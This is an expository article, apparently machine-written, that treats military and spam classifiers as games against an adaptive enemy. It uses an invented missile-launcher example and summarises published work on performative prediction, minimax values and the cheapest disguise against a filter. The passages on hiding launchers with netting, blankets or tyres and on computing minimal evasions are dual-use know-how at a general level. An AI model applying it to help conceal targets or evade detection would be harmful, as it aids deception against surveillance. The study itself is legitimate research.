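# Classifier reliability as the outcome of a game between a military fielder and an adaptive enemy

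## Why does a classifier's error rate depend on the enemy?

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. Developers train it on examples whose class is already known, and it then classifies new inputs. Armed forces use classifiers to find objects in sensor data, such as aircraft in satellite pictures, trucks in drone video and missile launchers in heat images. This section is about how often a classifier goes wrong when the enemy whose equipment it looks for knows about it and can respond.

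Two names recur throughout. The fielder is the side that deploys the classifier, and the enemy is the side that chooses or alters what the classifier sees. (Research papers usually write "learner" or "defender" for the fielder and "adversary" or "attacker" for the enemy.)

### Misses, false alarms and the random sample

A classifier that separates targets from harmless objects can miss a real target or raise a false alarm by labelling a harmless object a target. Most classifiers compute a score and compare it with a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, and raising it does the reverse, so the fielder's best setting depends on the job. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a chapter from a report on how the US Air Force tests AI, notes that a targeting system may be worth setting to overlook some targets so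 that its alarms are real. For surveillance, the fielder may well prefer extra false alarms to missed targets.

Combining both kinds of error into one rate can make a useless classifier look accurate. Suppose a drone photographs 1,000 objects and ten of them are launchers. A program that labels every object harmless has an error rate of only 1% but misses all ten launchers. Testers therefore also report the miss rate, the share of real targets that the classifier fails to recognise, which is 100% for this program. Most of what follows concerns misses, because an enemy who hides is trying to cause them.

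To measure an error rate, testers set aside labelled cases that the developers did not use in training, run the classifier on them and count the mistakes. The result is a random-sample error rate: the share of errors on test cases drawn independently from a fixed distribution. "Distribution" means everything the sensor might see, together with how often it would see it. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, write the quantity that testers are after as

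Risk(θ, D) = E[ℓ(θ; z)], with z drawn from D.

Here θ is the model, D is the distribution, and z is a single case, a sensor reading with its true class. The loss ℓ is the penalty for the model's answer on that case, and E is the average over all cases in D. If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, the risk is the error rate, or the miss rate when D contains only real targets. Testers can't run every possible case, so they estimate the risk by averaging the loss over n sampled cases.

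The estimate is reliable for launchers drawn from D. If a model truly misses 2% of them, a sample of 1,000 will produce about 20 misses, with a standard error of roughly 0.44 percentage points. A sample of 100,000 cuts the standard error to a tenth of that. But a larger sample only improves the estimate for D, and the launchers in the field may come from a different distribution.

### When the data depend on the model

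The data a classifier receives often changes for ordinary reasons. The National Academies mention landscapes that slowly change in satellite images, dirt on a sensor, and updates to the sensor's software. Engineers call this drift, and they usually handle it by continually collecting recent data and retraining. In *Adversarial Classification*, an early attempt to treat classification as a game, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) explained that this remedy falls short against an opponent because methods for drift let the data change over time but do not let the change be "a function of the classifier itself". Dirt builds up on a lens at the same rate whichever model is running, but an enemy chooses a disguise in response to the model.

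Hardt and Mendler-Dünner trace this worry to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the activity it was meant to predict. Some such predictions are self-fulfilling. For example, a video site that predicts a visitor will like a clip shows it prominently, and the visitor watches it. Others are self-defeating, as when a traffic service reports an empty road and drivers fill it. A target classifier's predictions are self-defeating against a competent enemy, because the better the classifier is known to work on a signature, the more reason the enemy has to stop showing that signature.

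Perdomo and colleagues gave this dependence a notation in *Performative Prediction* (2020), the paper from which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey takes its title. They replace the fixed D with a distribution map D(θ), which gives the data that result from deploying model θ. The figure that matters to someone deploying the model then becomes

Risk(θ, D(θ)).

The model now determines both the classifier's answers and, through D(θ), the cases it receives. If D(θ) is the same for every θ, this reduces to the textbook case. The notation allows any cause for the shift, such as drivers changing route or, in strategic classification, individuals altering their features before they are classified. In war, the cause is an opponent who wants the classifier to fail. This makes D(θ) easier to predict than a crowd's reaction would be, provided the fielder has judged the opponent correctly.

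An enemy can adapt with little effort. In 2023 satellite photographs showed Russian Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at the Engels-2 air base with tyres laid across their wings. Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), the transcript of a public discussion at a Washington think tank, that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on its wings. Moore added that if the fielder then needs six months to retrain, the enemy can put "something else on top" the next day. Moore did not name Russia, but The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* (2024) linked the remark to the Russian bombers and took it as official confirmation that the tyres were meant to confuse computer vision. Other observers had thought they might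 be physical protection against drones. Moore gave no miss rates, so the size of the effect remains unknown.

At the same event, Gregory Allen of CSIS drew a comparison with self-driving cars, whose developers can count on stop signs staying red from one week to the next. He also cited a colleague's judgement that Russian tactics in Ukraine change weekly.

### The launcher example

In game theory, a player is a side that makes a choice, here the fielder or the enemy. A tactic is a way the enemy can change what the sensor sees, and changing nothing also counts as a tactic. *Techniques to Camouflage and Deceive AI/ML or Autonomous Systems on the Battlefield* (Piner and Motes, 2021), prepared for a US defence information centre, collects real candidates from open sources, including flooding the light source, retroreflectors and masking. A payoff is a number that measures how well a player does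 under a given combination of choices. A best response is the choice that gives a player the highest payoff, given the other player's choice.

Every later section uses the following example, which is invented, including its numbers. A fielder wants to find mobile missile launchers and can deploy one of two models. Model A recognises a launcher by its shape, and Model B recognises it by its heat. The enemy can leave a launcher in the open, drape it in netting that breaks up its outline, or cover it with a thermal blanket.

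| Enemy's tactic | Model A (shape) misses | Model B (heat) misses |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment | 2% | 6% |
| Netting | 50% | 15% |
| Thermal blanket | 10% | 40% |

Both models raise false alarms equally often, so they differ only in their misses. The enemy's payoff is the share of launchers missed, and the fielder loses whatever the enemy gains. The uneven rows have some basis in how sensors work. The War Zone's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* notes that a vivid paint scheme may interfere with an optical camera but leave an infrared one unaffected, especially at longer wavelengths.

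Suppose the testers have a random sample of launchers photographed before anyone had a reason to hide them. Model A misses 2 in 100 and Model B misses 6 in 100. On that evidence A is the better model, and a larger sample would only make the fielder more confident in choosing it.

If the enemy knows which model is in use and hiding costs nothing, it will choose the option with the highest miss rate. Model A's miss rates are 2%, 50% and 10%, so the enemy puts every launcher under netting and A misses 50% of them. Model B's are 6%, 15% and 40%, so the enemy puts a blanket over every launcher and B misses 40%. The ranking has reversed, although neither model has changed and every number in the table was correct from the start.

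Hardt and Mendler-Dünner split a deployed model's risk into its risk on the data as they stood before deployment, plus whatever the shift in the data adds. This split shows where the reversal comes from. Model A's risk is 2 + 48 = 50, and Model B's is 6 + 34 = 40. A's first term is four points lower than B's, but its second is fourteen points higher, and the random sample measures only the first.

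Testers should photograph some hidden launchers as well, since otherwise nobody would know the lower two rows of the table. But pooling all the photographs into one test set does not give the error rates the fielder will face, which are 50% with Model A or 40% with Model B. With 80% of the launchers in the open, 10% under netting and 10% under blankets, A misses 7.6% and B misses 10.3%, so A still does better. With equal thirds, the two are almost level, at 20.7% for A and 20.3% for B. No mixture produces both 50% for A and 40% for B, because A misses 50% only if every launcher is under netting, and B misses 15% of those same launchers. The two figures come from different sets of launchers, and which set exists depends on which model the fielder deployed.

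Retraining on fresh data has the same problem, as Dalvi and colleagues pointed out about drift. Suppose a fielder deploys model A, the enemy covers its launchers with netting, and the fielder compares A with model B on new drone images. A misses 50% of the launchers and B misses 15%, so the fielder switches to B. The enemy then replaces the netting with blankets. B starts missing 40%, and a new comparison shows that A would miss only 10%. The fielder switches back to A, and the enemy goes back to netting. Each comparison was accurate for the launchers observed at the time, but the enemy changed its camouflage after each switch, so the fielder never achieved the expected miss rates of 15% and 10%.

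Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if it is the best available model on the data that its own deployment brings about. Neither A nor B qualifies. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give ε < γ/β as a sufficient condition for retraining to settle down when the loss is suitably smooth and curved. Here ε measures how far the data move when the model's parameters change a little, γ how sharply the loss curves as the parameters change, and β how strongly the slope of the loss reacts to a change in the data. Roughly, a small change to the model must cause only a small change in the data. That may be fairly accurate for loan applicants, but not for an enemy who moves every launcher from netting to blankets the day the other model appears. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) uses a broader notion of stability, in which the learner draws a model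 at random from a mixture.

The 50% and 40% figures in the launcher example assume that the fielder commits to one model and that the enemy can identify it. Here too, a fielder who chooses between A and B at random and keeps the choice secret can reduce the miss rate below 40%. The figures also assume that the enemy can use either netting or blankets on any launcher at no cost, but not both at once, and wants only to stay hidden.

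## What number does the game give?

In the launcher example, m(θ, t) is the share of launchers that model θ misses when the enemy uses tactic t. From the table, m(A, netting) is 50% and m(B, netting) is 15%. The game is zero-sum because the fielder loses whatever the enemy gains. The miss rate also depends on who has to commit first and whether a side may choose at random, so the same six numbers in the table can give 15%, 28.5% or 40%.

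### Committing to a single choice

If the fielder has to commit first and the enemy can see the chosen model, the fielder compares the two worst cases already worked out and takes the lower one:

min over θ of max over t of m(θ, t) = min(50%, 40%) = 40%.

This is the minimax figure.

Now suppose that the enemy has to commit first, to one tactic for every launcher, and that the fielder sees the tactic before choosing a model. The fielder would use A against launchers in the open and miss 2%, B against netting and miss 15%, and A against blankets and miss 10%. The enemy picks the tactic that leaves the fielder worst off:

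max over t of min over θ of m(θ, t) = max(2%, 15%, 10%) = 15%.

This is the maximin figure, and it can never exceed the minimax figure. The best model against a given tactic misses no more launchers than any other model does against it, and each model's worst case is at least as bad as its result against that tactic. So moving second is never a disadvantage in a zero-sum game, and here the advantage is 25 percentage points. In *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, a study of classifiers under attack, Pydi and Jog (2022) say that a game has "zero duality gap" when the two figures are equal. The order of moves then makes no difference, and the shared figure is the value of the game.

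A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither side gains by departing alone. In symbols, (θ*, t*) is one if

m(θ*, t) ≤ m(θ*, t*) ≤ m(θ, t*) for every tactic t and every model θ.

The left-hand inequality means that the enemy has no better tactic than t* against θ*, and the right-hand inequality means that the fielder has no better model than θ* against t*. No pair in the launcher example satisfies both. In every pair, one side can do better by switching, which is why retraining on fresh images eventually led the fielder back to a model it had already used.

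### Choosing at random

Both sides can escape the circle with a mixed strategy, a choice made at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose that before each flight the fielder draws Model A with probability p and Model B otherwise, and that the enemy knows p but not the result of the draw. The expected miss rates, in per cent, are:

- no concealment: 2p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − 4p
- netting: 50p + 15(1 − p) = 15 + 35p
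- thermal blanket: 10p + 40(1 − p) = 40 − 30p

Using A more often makes netting more attractive to the enemy and blankets less so. The enemy will choose whichever disguise is missed more often, so the fielder does best by making the two miss rates equal. Setting 15 + 35p = 40 − 30p gives 65p = 25, or p = 5/13. Either disguise then has a miss rate of 15 + 35 × 5/13 = 370/13, or about 28.5%. A launcher left in the open is missed only 4.5% of the time, so the enemy leaves none there.

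The enemy can make the same calculation. Suppose it puts a share q of its launchers under netting and the rest under blankets, and the fielder knows q but not which launcher has which. In per cent, Model A misses 50q + 10(1 − q) = 10 + 40q of the launchers, and Model B misses 15q + 40(1 − q) = 40 − 25q. These are equal when q = 6/13, where both models miss 370/13, or about 28.5%. Whatever the other side does, the fielder can keep the expected miss rate from rising above this level, and the enemy can keep it from falling below.

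John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every zero-sum game with finitely many options has such a figure once both sides may randomise:

min over p of max over q of m(p, q) = max over q of min over p of m(p, q) = v.

Here p and q are each side's probabilities, m(p, q) is the resulting average miss rate, and v is the value. *Game Theory, Alive* (Karlin and Peres, 2015) explains that each side can guarantee v even if the other knows its probabilities. An enemy who also learns the result of the draw again faces a single known model.

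The pair p = 5/13 and q = 6/13 is a Nash equilibrium. When both sides play these strategies, the average error rate, called the equilibrium error rate, is 28.5%. If the enemy puts every launcher under netting, a flight with Model A misses half of them and a flight with Model B misses 15%. Against the enemy's equilibrium mix, each model misses 28.5%.

The fielder can benefit from randomizing without getting the odds exactly right. Tossing a fair coin between A and B gives 32.5% against netting and 25% against blankets, so the worst case is 32.5%. That is four points above the game's value but 7.5 points better than committing openly to Model B.

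### Commitment and ties

In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other sees the commitment and responds. The first player is the leader and the second is the follower. Gao, Liu and Yu (2022), in *Achieve Optimal Adversarial Accuracy for Adversarial Deep Learning using Stackelberg Game*, give a formal definition, which in the notation used here has two steps. First collect the enemy's best responses to each model:

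BR(θ) = the set of tactics t for which m(θ, t) is largest.

A Stackelberg equilibrium is a pair (θ*, t*) with the smallest m(θ, t) among all pairs in which t belongs to BR(θ). If the fielder must commit to a single model, the equilibrium is (B, blanket), with a miss rate of 40%. If it can instead commit to odds, it chooses 5/13 and the miss rate is 28.5%. With randomisation, a zero-sum game has the same value whether the fielder announces its odds first or both sides choose at once.

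At 5/13 the enemy is indifferent between netting and blankets, so the definition needs a rule for breaking ties. Gao and colleagues' version takes the minimum over pairs, so it in effect breaks ties in the leader's favor. This is harmless in a zero-sum game, because two tactics that are equally good for the enemy are equally bad for the fielder, but not when the fielder cares about something that the enemy doesn't.

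Suppose blankets also cause false alarms, perhaps because crews leave spare ones lying about. The fielder considers these false alarms as bad as missing another 5% of launchers, while the enemy still cares only about misses. If both sides choose at the same time, the odds don't change, because the false alarms add the same loss for both models. The miss rate stays at 28.5%, but the fielder's loss is 28.5 + 5 × 7/13, or about 31.2.

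If the fielder first announces that it will draw A with probability 5/13, its loss depends on how the enemy breaks the tie. Netting gives a loss of 28.5 and blankets give 33.5. The fielder can break the tie itself by raising the probability slightly, to 0.39. Netting then yields a miss rate of 28.65% and blankets 28.3%, so the enemy prefers netting. The fielder accepts slightly more misses and gets rid of the false alarms. By moving the probability closer to 5/13, it can bring its loss as near to 28.5 as it likes, which is the usual justification for assuming that ties break in the leader's favour. This works only if the fielder can randomise and knows the enemy's payoffs precisely. A fielder that has to commit to a single model can't adjust the probability, so it is safer to assume that the enemy breaks ties against it.

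### When the error rate is neither side's payoff

Strictly speaking, a game has a value only if it is constant-sum, meaning that the two payoffs always add up to the same number (zero in a zero-sum game). In the example with the stray blankets, the miss rate is the enemy's payoff but no longer the fielder's. If concealment also has drawbacks for the enemy, the miss rate is neither side's payoff. It is then a by-product of both sides pursuing other goals, and a game with several equilibria may have several equilibrium error rates.

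Whether a game still has a value can depend on how the analyst handles false alarms. Farokhi (2019), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Adversarial Linear Support Vector Classification*, limits them by requiring the classifier to label at least a fixed share of harmless cases correctly. The classifier maximises detections within that limit, and the attacker maximises misses within a limit on how far it alters the data. Every target is either detected or missed, so the two payoffs always add up to one. The launcher example gets the same result by assuming that both models raise false alarms equally often.

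Yasodharan and Loiseau (2019), in *Nonzero-sum Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Games*, put the costs into the payoffs:

- attacker's payoff = miss rate − cost of the disguise
- defender's payoff = −(miss rate + γ × false-alarm rate)

The weight γ reflects how common attackers are and how much a false alarm matters compared with a miss. The two payoffs don't add up to a constant, and Yasodharan and Loiseau warn that the convenient properties of zero-sum games do not carry over. For their numerical work, however, they solve what they call the "zero-sum equivalent game". Such a game exists because the disguise cost depends only on the attacker's choice and the false-alarm rate only on the defender's. Adding γ × false-alarm rate to the attacker's payoff, and the disguise cost to the defender's, makes the payoffs sum to zero without changing either side's best responses. The new game's value combines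 misses, false alarms and disguise costs, so the miss rate has to be calculated separately from the equilibrium strategies. This method works only when both sides choose at once, because a leader who commits first would be minimising a different quantity.

### The random sample as a game with one move

The equilibrium error rate depends on the list of tactics. The table below gives solutions to the original launcher example for shorter lists, with the fielder allowed to randomise whenever that helps.

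| Tactics open to the enemy | Fielder's best choice | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| No concealment only | Model A | 2% |
| No concealment or thermal blanket | Model A | 10% |
| No concealment or netting | Model B | 15% |
| All three | Model A with probability 5/13 | 28.5% |

In the top row the enemy has no choice to make, so minimax and maximin are both 2%, the lower of 2% and 6%, and the fielder only has to pick the model with the best score on a random sample of launchers in the open. The random-sample error rate is the special case in which the enemy has no moves. If the testers' sample includes some hidden launchers, it measures a game in which the enemy can produce only that mixture of hidden and open launchers.

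In the middle rows, each side makes a single choice at equilibrium, so the fielder doesn't need to randomize. Model A works fairly well when blankets are the only disguise, and Model B does when netting is. Blankets alone produce fewer misses than netting alone, but adding them to netting raises the miss rate from 15% to 28.5%, because neither model works well against both. A tester who tried each disguise separately, with the better model each time, would report 15% as the worst case.

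Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021), in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*, state the special case for an attacker who can shift each input x by up to a distance ε. They define the adversarial risk of a model as

R_ε(θ) = E[ the largest loss ℓ(θ; x′, y) over all x′ within ε of x ],

where y is the true class. When ε is zero, the only x′ available is x itself and the formula becomes the ordinary risk. They also show that randomising cannot lower the best achievable risk in that case. A coin toss between models helps only against someone who can respond.

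Treating an error rate as the outcome of a game is older than machine learning. Wald (1950) showed in *Statistical Decision Functions* that a statistician's problem can be read as a von Neumann zero-sum game. In one of his examples, a buyer must accept or reject a batch of goods. The buyer would accept if the share of defective units were below some threshold, but inspecting every unit costs too much, so the buyer decides from a small random sample. A decision function is a rule that turns the sample into a decision, and its risk depends on the unknown share of defects. A minimax rule minimizes the highest risk over all possible shares.

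The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Statistical game* describes a game with matching roles, in which nature chooses the process that generates the data, the statistician chooses the rule, and nature's payoff is the statistician's loss. Wald (1949) proved that minimax rules exist under fairly weak conditions. The article covers losses of 0 or 1, which make the risk an error rate.

The batch isn't chosen to make the buyer lose, so guarding against the worst possible batch can be needlessly cautious. This objection to the minimax rule is much weaker in the launcher example, where the enemy wants the fielder to fail. The rule still depends on Wald's list of possible distributions, which for the fielder is the list of things the enemy can do.

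### Does a value exist when the enemy can alter the input?

Much of the research on classifiers under attack concerns small changes to an input, such as changes to an image's pixels. The attacker then has infinitely many moves, and a fielder who can train any neural network has infinitely many models. Von Neumann's theorem for finite games doesn't cover this case, so showing that the game has a value requires a separate proof.

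Meunier and colleagues begin with an example small enough to check by hand. Points on a line belong to two equally common classes. All the negative points sit at 0, and the positive points sit at −1 or +1 with equal chance. One classifier labels everything to the left of −1/2 as positive, and the other labels everything to the right of +1/2 as positive. Each mislabels half of the positive points, so its error rate without an attack is 1/4. An attacker who can move every point by up to 1 raises this to 1 for either classifier. If the fielder chooses between the two by coin toss, the error rate under attack drops to 3/4, because the attacker has to move the points at 0 either left or right, and each move makes only one of the classifiers mislabel them. If the attacker had to commit openly to moving them right, the fielder would use the left-hand classifier and the error rate would be 1/2. These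 three error rates, 1/2, 3/4 and 1, follow the same order as the 15%, 28.5% and 40% in the launcher example.

They then prove that the duality gap is zero when both sides may randomise, provided the loss is bounded and non-negative and satisfies a mild continuity condition in the input. The attacker always has an optimal strategy. The fielder may only be able to get arbitrarily close to the optimum, but if it is choosing among finitely many models, an exact equilibrium exists. The attacker gains nothing by randomising against a fixed mixture of classifiers, just as netting alone does as well as any mix against a fielder who plays 5/13. The attacker needs to randomise only when it has to choose without seeing the fielder's strategy.

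Pydi and Jog reach a stronger conclusion from a different starting point. They consider two classes in ordinary d-dimensional space and let the fielder label any region of that space as positive, provided that the region is measurable (a technical condition that rules out only pathological sets). A Nash equilibrium then exists without any randomising. When the classes are equally common, the value is

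v = ½ (1 − d),

where d is the smallest total variation distance that the attacker can create between the two classes. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. The attacker makes the classes look as alike as its budget allows, and the fielder is left with the errors that even a perfect classifier would make on the result.

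The two theorems are consistent. The coin toss was useful in the first setting because the fielder had only a short list of models, and it has no purpose in the second. Meunier and colleagues' own example shows the difference. With only the two given classifiers, the value is 3/4. But a fielder who may use any region can label every point negative and be wrong exactly half the time, whatever the attacker does. The attacker can also guarantee 1/2 by moving every point to 0, where nothing separates the classes. The value is therefore 1/2, and neither side has to randomise. The launcher fielder may also need the coin only because its list is short, since a single model that used both shape and heat might do better than any draw between A and B.

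Real fielders fall between these cases, because they train networks of a fixed size and usually deploy one of them. Gao and colleagues show that a Stackelberg equilibrium still exists in this setting if the classifier moves first, the network's parameters stay within fixed bounds and the loss is continuous. A Nash equilibrium need not exist. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) has similar results for an attacker who shifts the whole data distribution, where only the Nash equilibrium requires the loss to be convex in the model's parameters. This is a serious restriction because, as Meunier and colleagues point out, earlier work proved that no convex loss is a good stand-in for the error count when an attacker is present.

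Other changes to the game also change the answer. In *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks* (2020), the attacker pays a penalty for changing inputs, and no equilibrium exists unless at least one player randomises. Frank and Niles-Weed (2022), in *Existence and Minimax Theorems for Adversarial Surrogate Risks in Binary Classification*, prove a minimax theorem for the smoother losses that developers use in training instead of the error count. So it is safe to speak of "the value of the game" only after specifying the models, the attacker's moves and the loss.

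The proofs don't establish how much a fielder would gain from randomising in practice. Meunier and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with mixtures of up to four image networks. The mixtures beat a single network trained against the same kind of attack by a little more than 1%. Training took about four times as long with two networks and twelve times as long with four, and the team thought the experiments required too much computing to support precise conclusions. The launcher fielder gains 11.5 points from randomising, but only because the invented models have opposite weaknesses. Real networks often share weaknesses, so an altered image that fools one will frequently fool another, and choosing between them at random then achieves little.

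### Error after many observations

So far each launcher has had one chance to be found, but a drone may collect many readings of the same object before anyone has to decide what it is. Yasodharan and Loiseau's game covers this situation. A harmless object produces n readings drawn independently from a fixed distribution H. An attacker picks a distribution S from a permitted set, incurs a penalty that depends on S, and produces n readings drawn independently from S. The defender looks at all n readings and then decides whether an attacker is present.

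An equilibrium provably exists if both sides may randomise. The defender can play its equilibrium strategy with a likelihood-ratio test, which compares how probable the readings are under the attacker's mix of distributions and under H. The total error, meaning misses plus weighted false alarms, shrinks towards zero as the number of readings n grows. With enough readings the defender catches nearly every disguise, so an expensive one gains the attacker almost nothing. The attacker's strategy therefore settles on S*, the cheapest distribution available. The error falls roughly as e^(−kn), where k is the textbook rate for telling H from S* without an opponent.

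This result needs an extra condition: every distribution open to the attacker must be closer to S* than to H. Yasodharan and Loiseau measure closeness by relative entropy,

D(μ‖ν) = Σ μ(i) log(μ(i)/ν(i)),

which is zero when μ and ν are identical and grows as they differ. They tested the theorem on readings that are either 0 or 1. Harmless objects gave a 1 half of the time, and the attacker's cheapest option gave a 1 in 80% of readings. The computed equilibria approached the predicted rate of 0.054.

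In a second experiment the attacker could choose any frequency of 1s from 60% to 90%, with the smallest penalty at 90%. This breaks the condition, because 60% is closer to the harmless 50% than to 90%. The textbook rate would be 0.111, but the computed rate settled at around 0.032. Ignoring constant factors, the error after 100 readings would be about 1.5 in 100,000 at the textbook rate and about 4 in 100 at the computed rate. The attacker doesn't settle for 90% because a larger penalty can be worth accepting. Moving all the way to 60% lowers its payoff by 0.9, which is less than the 1 it would gain from a certain miss.

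A later paper, *Asymptotic Nash Equilibrium for the M-ary Sequential Adversarial Hypothesis Testing Game* (2022), lets the defender decide when to stop collecting readings. The error can fall faster if the adversary doesn't know which hypothesis is true and so must distort the readings the same way under each.

These results don't show that the launcher fielder can eliminate its 28.5% by taking more pictures. Hiding carries no penalty for the enemy in that example, so no single tactic has the lowest penalty, and Yasodharan and Loiseau's theorem excludes that case. The assumption of independent readings is also doubtful for a parked launcher. If Model A fails because netting has broken up the outline, it will probably fail for the same reason in the next photograph, so a hundred pictures may give the fielder little more information than one.

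## How does an enemy respond to a classifier it knows?

The enemy in the launcher example picks one of three ready-made tactics. A real enemy can often make many small changes to an object, in any combination, and each change imposes some burden on the enemy. To predict the result, the fielder has to find the least burdensome combination that evades the classifier. Dalvi and colleagues showed how to do this for spam filters, where the enemy is the spammer and a miss is a spam message that reaches the reader. They mention aerial surveillance as another possible use but tested their method only on email.

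### What each side is trying to gain

In the model, an object is a list of features x = (x₁, …, xₙ), such as whether a message contains each of n words. It is either malicious (+) or innocent (−). The enemy can turn a malicious object x into an altered object A(x) but can't touch innocent ones. The classifier C labels whatever arrives. The enemy chooses its alterations to maximise

E[ u_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x)) ].

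Here y is the object's true class, u_A is what the resulting label is worth to the enemy, and W is the cost of the alterations. Costs are additive, so changing three features costs the sum of the three separate prices. The fielder chooses C to maximise

E[ u_C(C(A(x)), y) − V(x) ],

where u_C rewards correct labels and penalises wrong ones, and V is the cost of measuring the features that the classifier uses. V could be large for a drone that has to fly somewhere to take a reading. For email it is negligible, so the experiments left this part of the model untested.

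The game isn't zero-sum, because the enemy's costs bring the fielder no benefit. Dalvi and colleagues proved that a Nash equilibrium exists if every alteration either costs one unit or is impossible, but left the general case open. Computing an equilibrium is usually infeasible, since even ten yes-or-no features allow 1,024 different objects and 2¹⁰²⁴ different classifiers. Dalvi and colleagues therefore followed the order of events they saw in practice. The fielder trains a classifier as if there were no enemy, the enemy finds its best response, and the fielder then finds the best response to that.

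### The cheapest disguise

The fielder's first classifier is naive Bayes, a standard method for spam filtering at the time. It treats the features as independent within each class, so the evidence from each one simply adds up:

score(x) = log [P(+)/P(−)] + Σ log [P(xᵢ|+)/P(xᵢ|−)].

The filter flags a message as spam if its score exceeds a threshold that depends on the fielder's utilities. In the experiments, a correct label had a utility of 1 and a miss had a utility of −1. If a false alarm has a utility of −10, the filter should flag a message only when it is more than (1 + 10)/(1 + 1) = 5.5 times as likely to be spam as not. If a false alarm has a utility of −1,000, the ratio must exceed 500.5.

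Because the score is a sum, a given change to a feature lowers it by the same amount whatever else the enemy changes. The enemy therefore needs a set of changes whose reductions add up to at least the gap between the score and the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues use the term "minimum cost camouflage" for the result of the lowest-cost set.

In a separate case from Models A and B, suppose a single classifier scores launchers on their outline, heat and tyre tracks. One launcher scores 2.2 above the threshold, and the enemy has three changes available.

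| Change | Reduction in score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Netting | 2.0 | 5 |
| Thermal blanket | 1.5 | 3 |
| Brushing out the tracks | 0.8 | 1 |

No single change lowers the score enough to evade the classifier, but any two together do. Netting and a blanket lower it by 3.5 at a cost of 8, netting and brushing by 2.8 at a cost of 6, and a blanket and brushing by 2.3 at a cost of 4. The enemy therefore prefers a blanket and brushing, even though netting is the most effective single change. It hides the launcher only if evasion is worth more than 4. If evasion is worth 3, the enemy changes nothing, because lowering the score doesn't help it if the score still exceeds the threshold.

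A small improvement in the classifier can sharply raise the cost of evasion. If the gap were 2.4, a blanket and brushing would no longer be enough, and the cheapest disguise that worked would cost 6. An enemy who values evasion at 5 would then leave the launcher in the open. The fielder could widen the gap by lowering the threshold, but that would cause more false alarms.

The spammer has thousands of words to choose from and can't check every combination. The task is a version of the knapsack problem, which has no known fast exact solution. Dalvi and colleagues rounded the scores to whole steps, solved the problem for small gaps in score, and used those answers to solve it for larger ones. This gave a solution as precise as they liked and took about half a second per message in the slowest of their experiments. The method assumes that the costs of separate changes add up, which would not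 hold for, say, a launcher that can't fire while covered.

### How the classifier adapts

A fielder who knows the enemy's costs can do the same calculation for every object the enemy might want to hide. The only probability that needs to change is P(x′|+), the chance that a malicious object looks like x′ when it reaches the classifier. The new value is

P_A(x′|+) = Σ P(x|+), summed over every x that the enemy would turn into x′.

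An object that the enemy would leave alone counts as turning into itself.

For example, suppose that 2% of lorries and 0.1% of undisguised launchers have a certain appearance x′. If lorries and launchers are equally common and both kinds of error are equally bad, the original classifier labels x′ harmless. But suppose x′ is also the easiest disguise for another 9.9% of launchers. Once the enemy has adapted, 10% of launchers have appearance x′, five times the share of lorries, so the adapted classifier flags it.

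The recalculation can also reduce false alarms. The adapted filter lets through a message that looks like spam if a spammer could easily have disguised it. A spammer would have done so, so the message is probably legitimate.

### The spam experiment

Dalvi and colleagues tested both filters on Ling-Spam, a collection of 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages sent to it. A simulated spammer gained 20 points for each spam message that got through. In the first version, it lost 1 point for each word it added, so it could add up to 20 words. In the second, it lost points for each character it added and could add up to 200 characters. In the third, it could replace up to 20 words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings. With a false-alarm penalty of 10, the filters missed the following numbers of spam messages.

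| What the spammer could do | Misses, ordinary filter | Misses, adapted filter |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94 | not tested |
| Add words | 481 | 93 |
| Add characters | 477 | 94 |
| Substitute synonyms | 408 | 164 |

The ordinary filter missed 19.5% of spam when the spammer didn't adapt and 100% when the spammer could add words. The adapted filter lowered the miss rate against added words to 19.3%, but it still missed 34% when the spammer used synonyms. The ordinary filter also blocked two legitimate messages, while the adapted one blocked none in the first two versions and one in the third.

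With the false-alarm penalty raised to 1,000, both filters required stronger evidence to flag a message. The ordinary filter then missed 165 spam messages when the spammer did not adapt and 481 when the spammer could add words, while the adapted filter missed 164. On a second collection, in which more than half the messages were spam, the attacks pushed the ordinary filter's average utility below zero.

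### Why 93 misses is not an equilibrium figure

The adapted filter did well partly because the spammer didn't know about it. Dalvi and colleagues assume that spammers believe they still face the original naive Bayes filter. Spammers therefore add just enough words to beat that filter, and the adapted filter is designed to catch exactly the messages that result.

If the fielder in the launcher example switches to Model B while the enemy still believes it faces Model A, the fielder will miss only 15% of the launchers until the enemy finds out and replaces its netting with blankets. The adapted spam filter's 93 misses correspond to this 15%, because both results last only as long as the enemy is mistaken about the classifier. Nobody has calculated how many messages the adapted filter would have missed if the spammer had known about it.

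Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio (2016), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification*, also criticise the 2004 model for letting each player adapt only once. They solve a related game in which both sides adapt fully, and find that the defender has to choose at random from a small set of rules. Each rule raises an alarm when the observed behaviour would bring an attacker a reward above a certain level. The attacker mostly imitates the kinds of normal behaviour that bring it the highest payoff.

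### A game that never settles

Dalvi and colleagues also let the game continue for many rounds. At the end of each round, the spammer trained its own naive Bayes model on the filter's decisions and used it to choose which words to add next. The filter then adapted to the new messages. The spammer's model was a simplification, since the adapted filter was no longer a naive Bayes model, but it performed nearly as well as the real filter.

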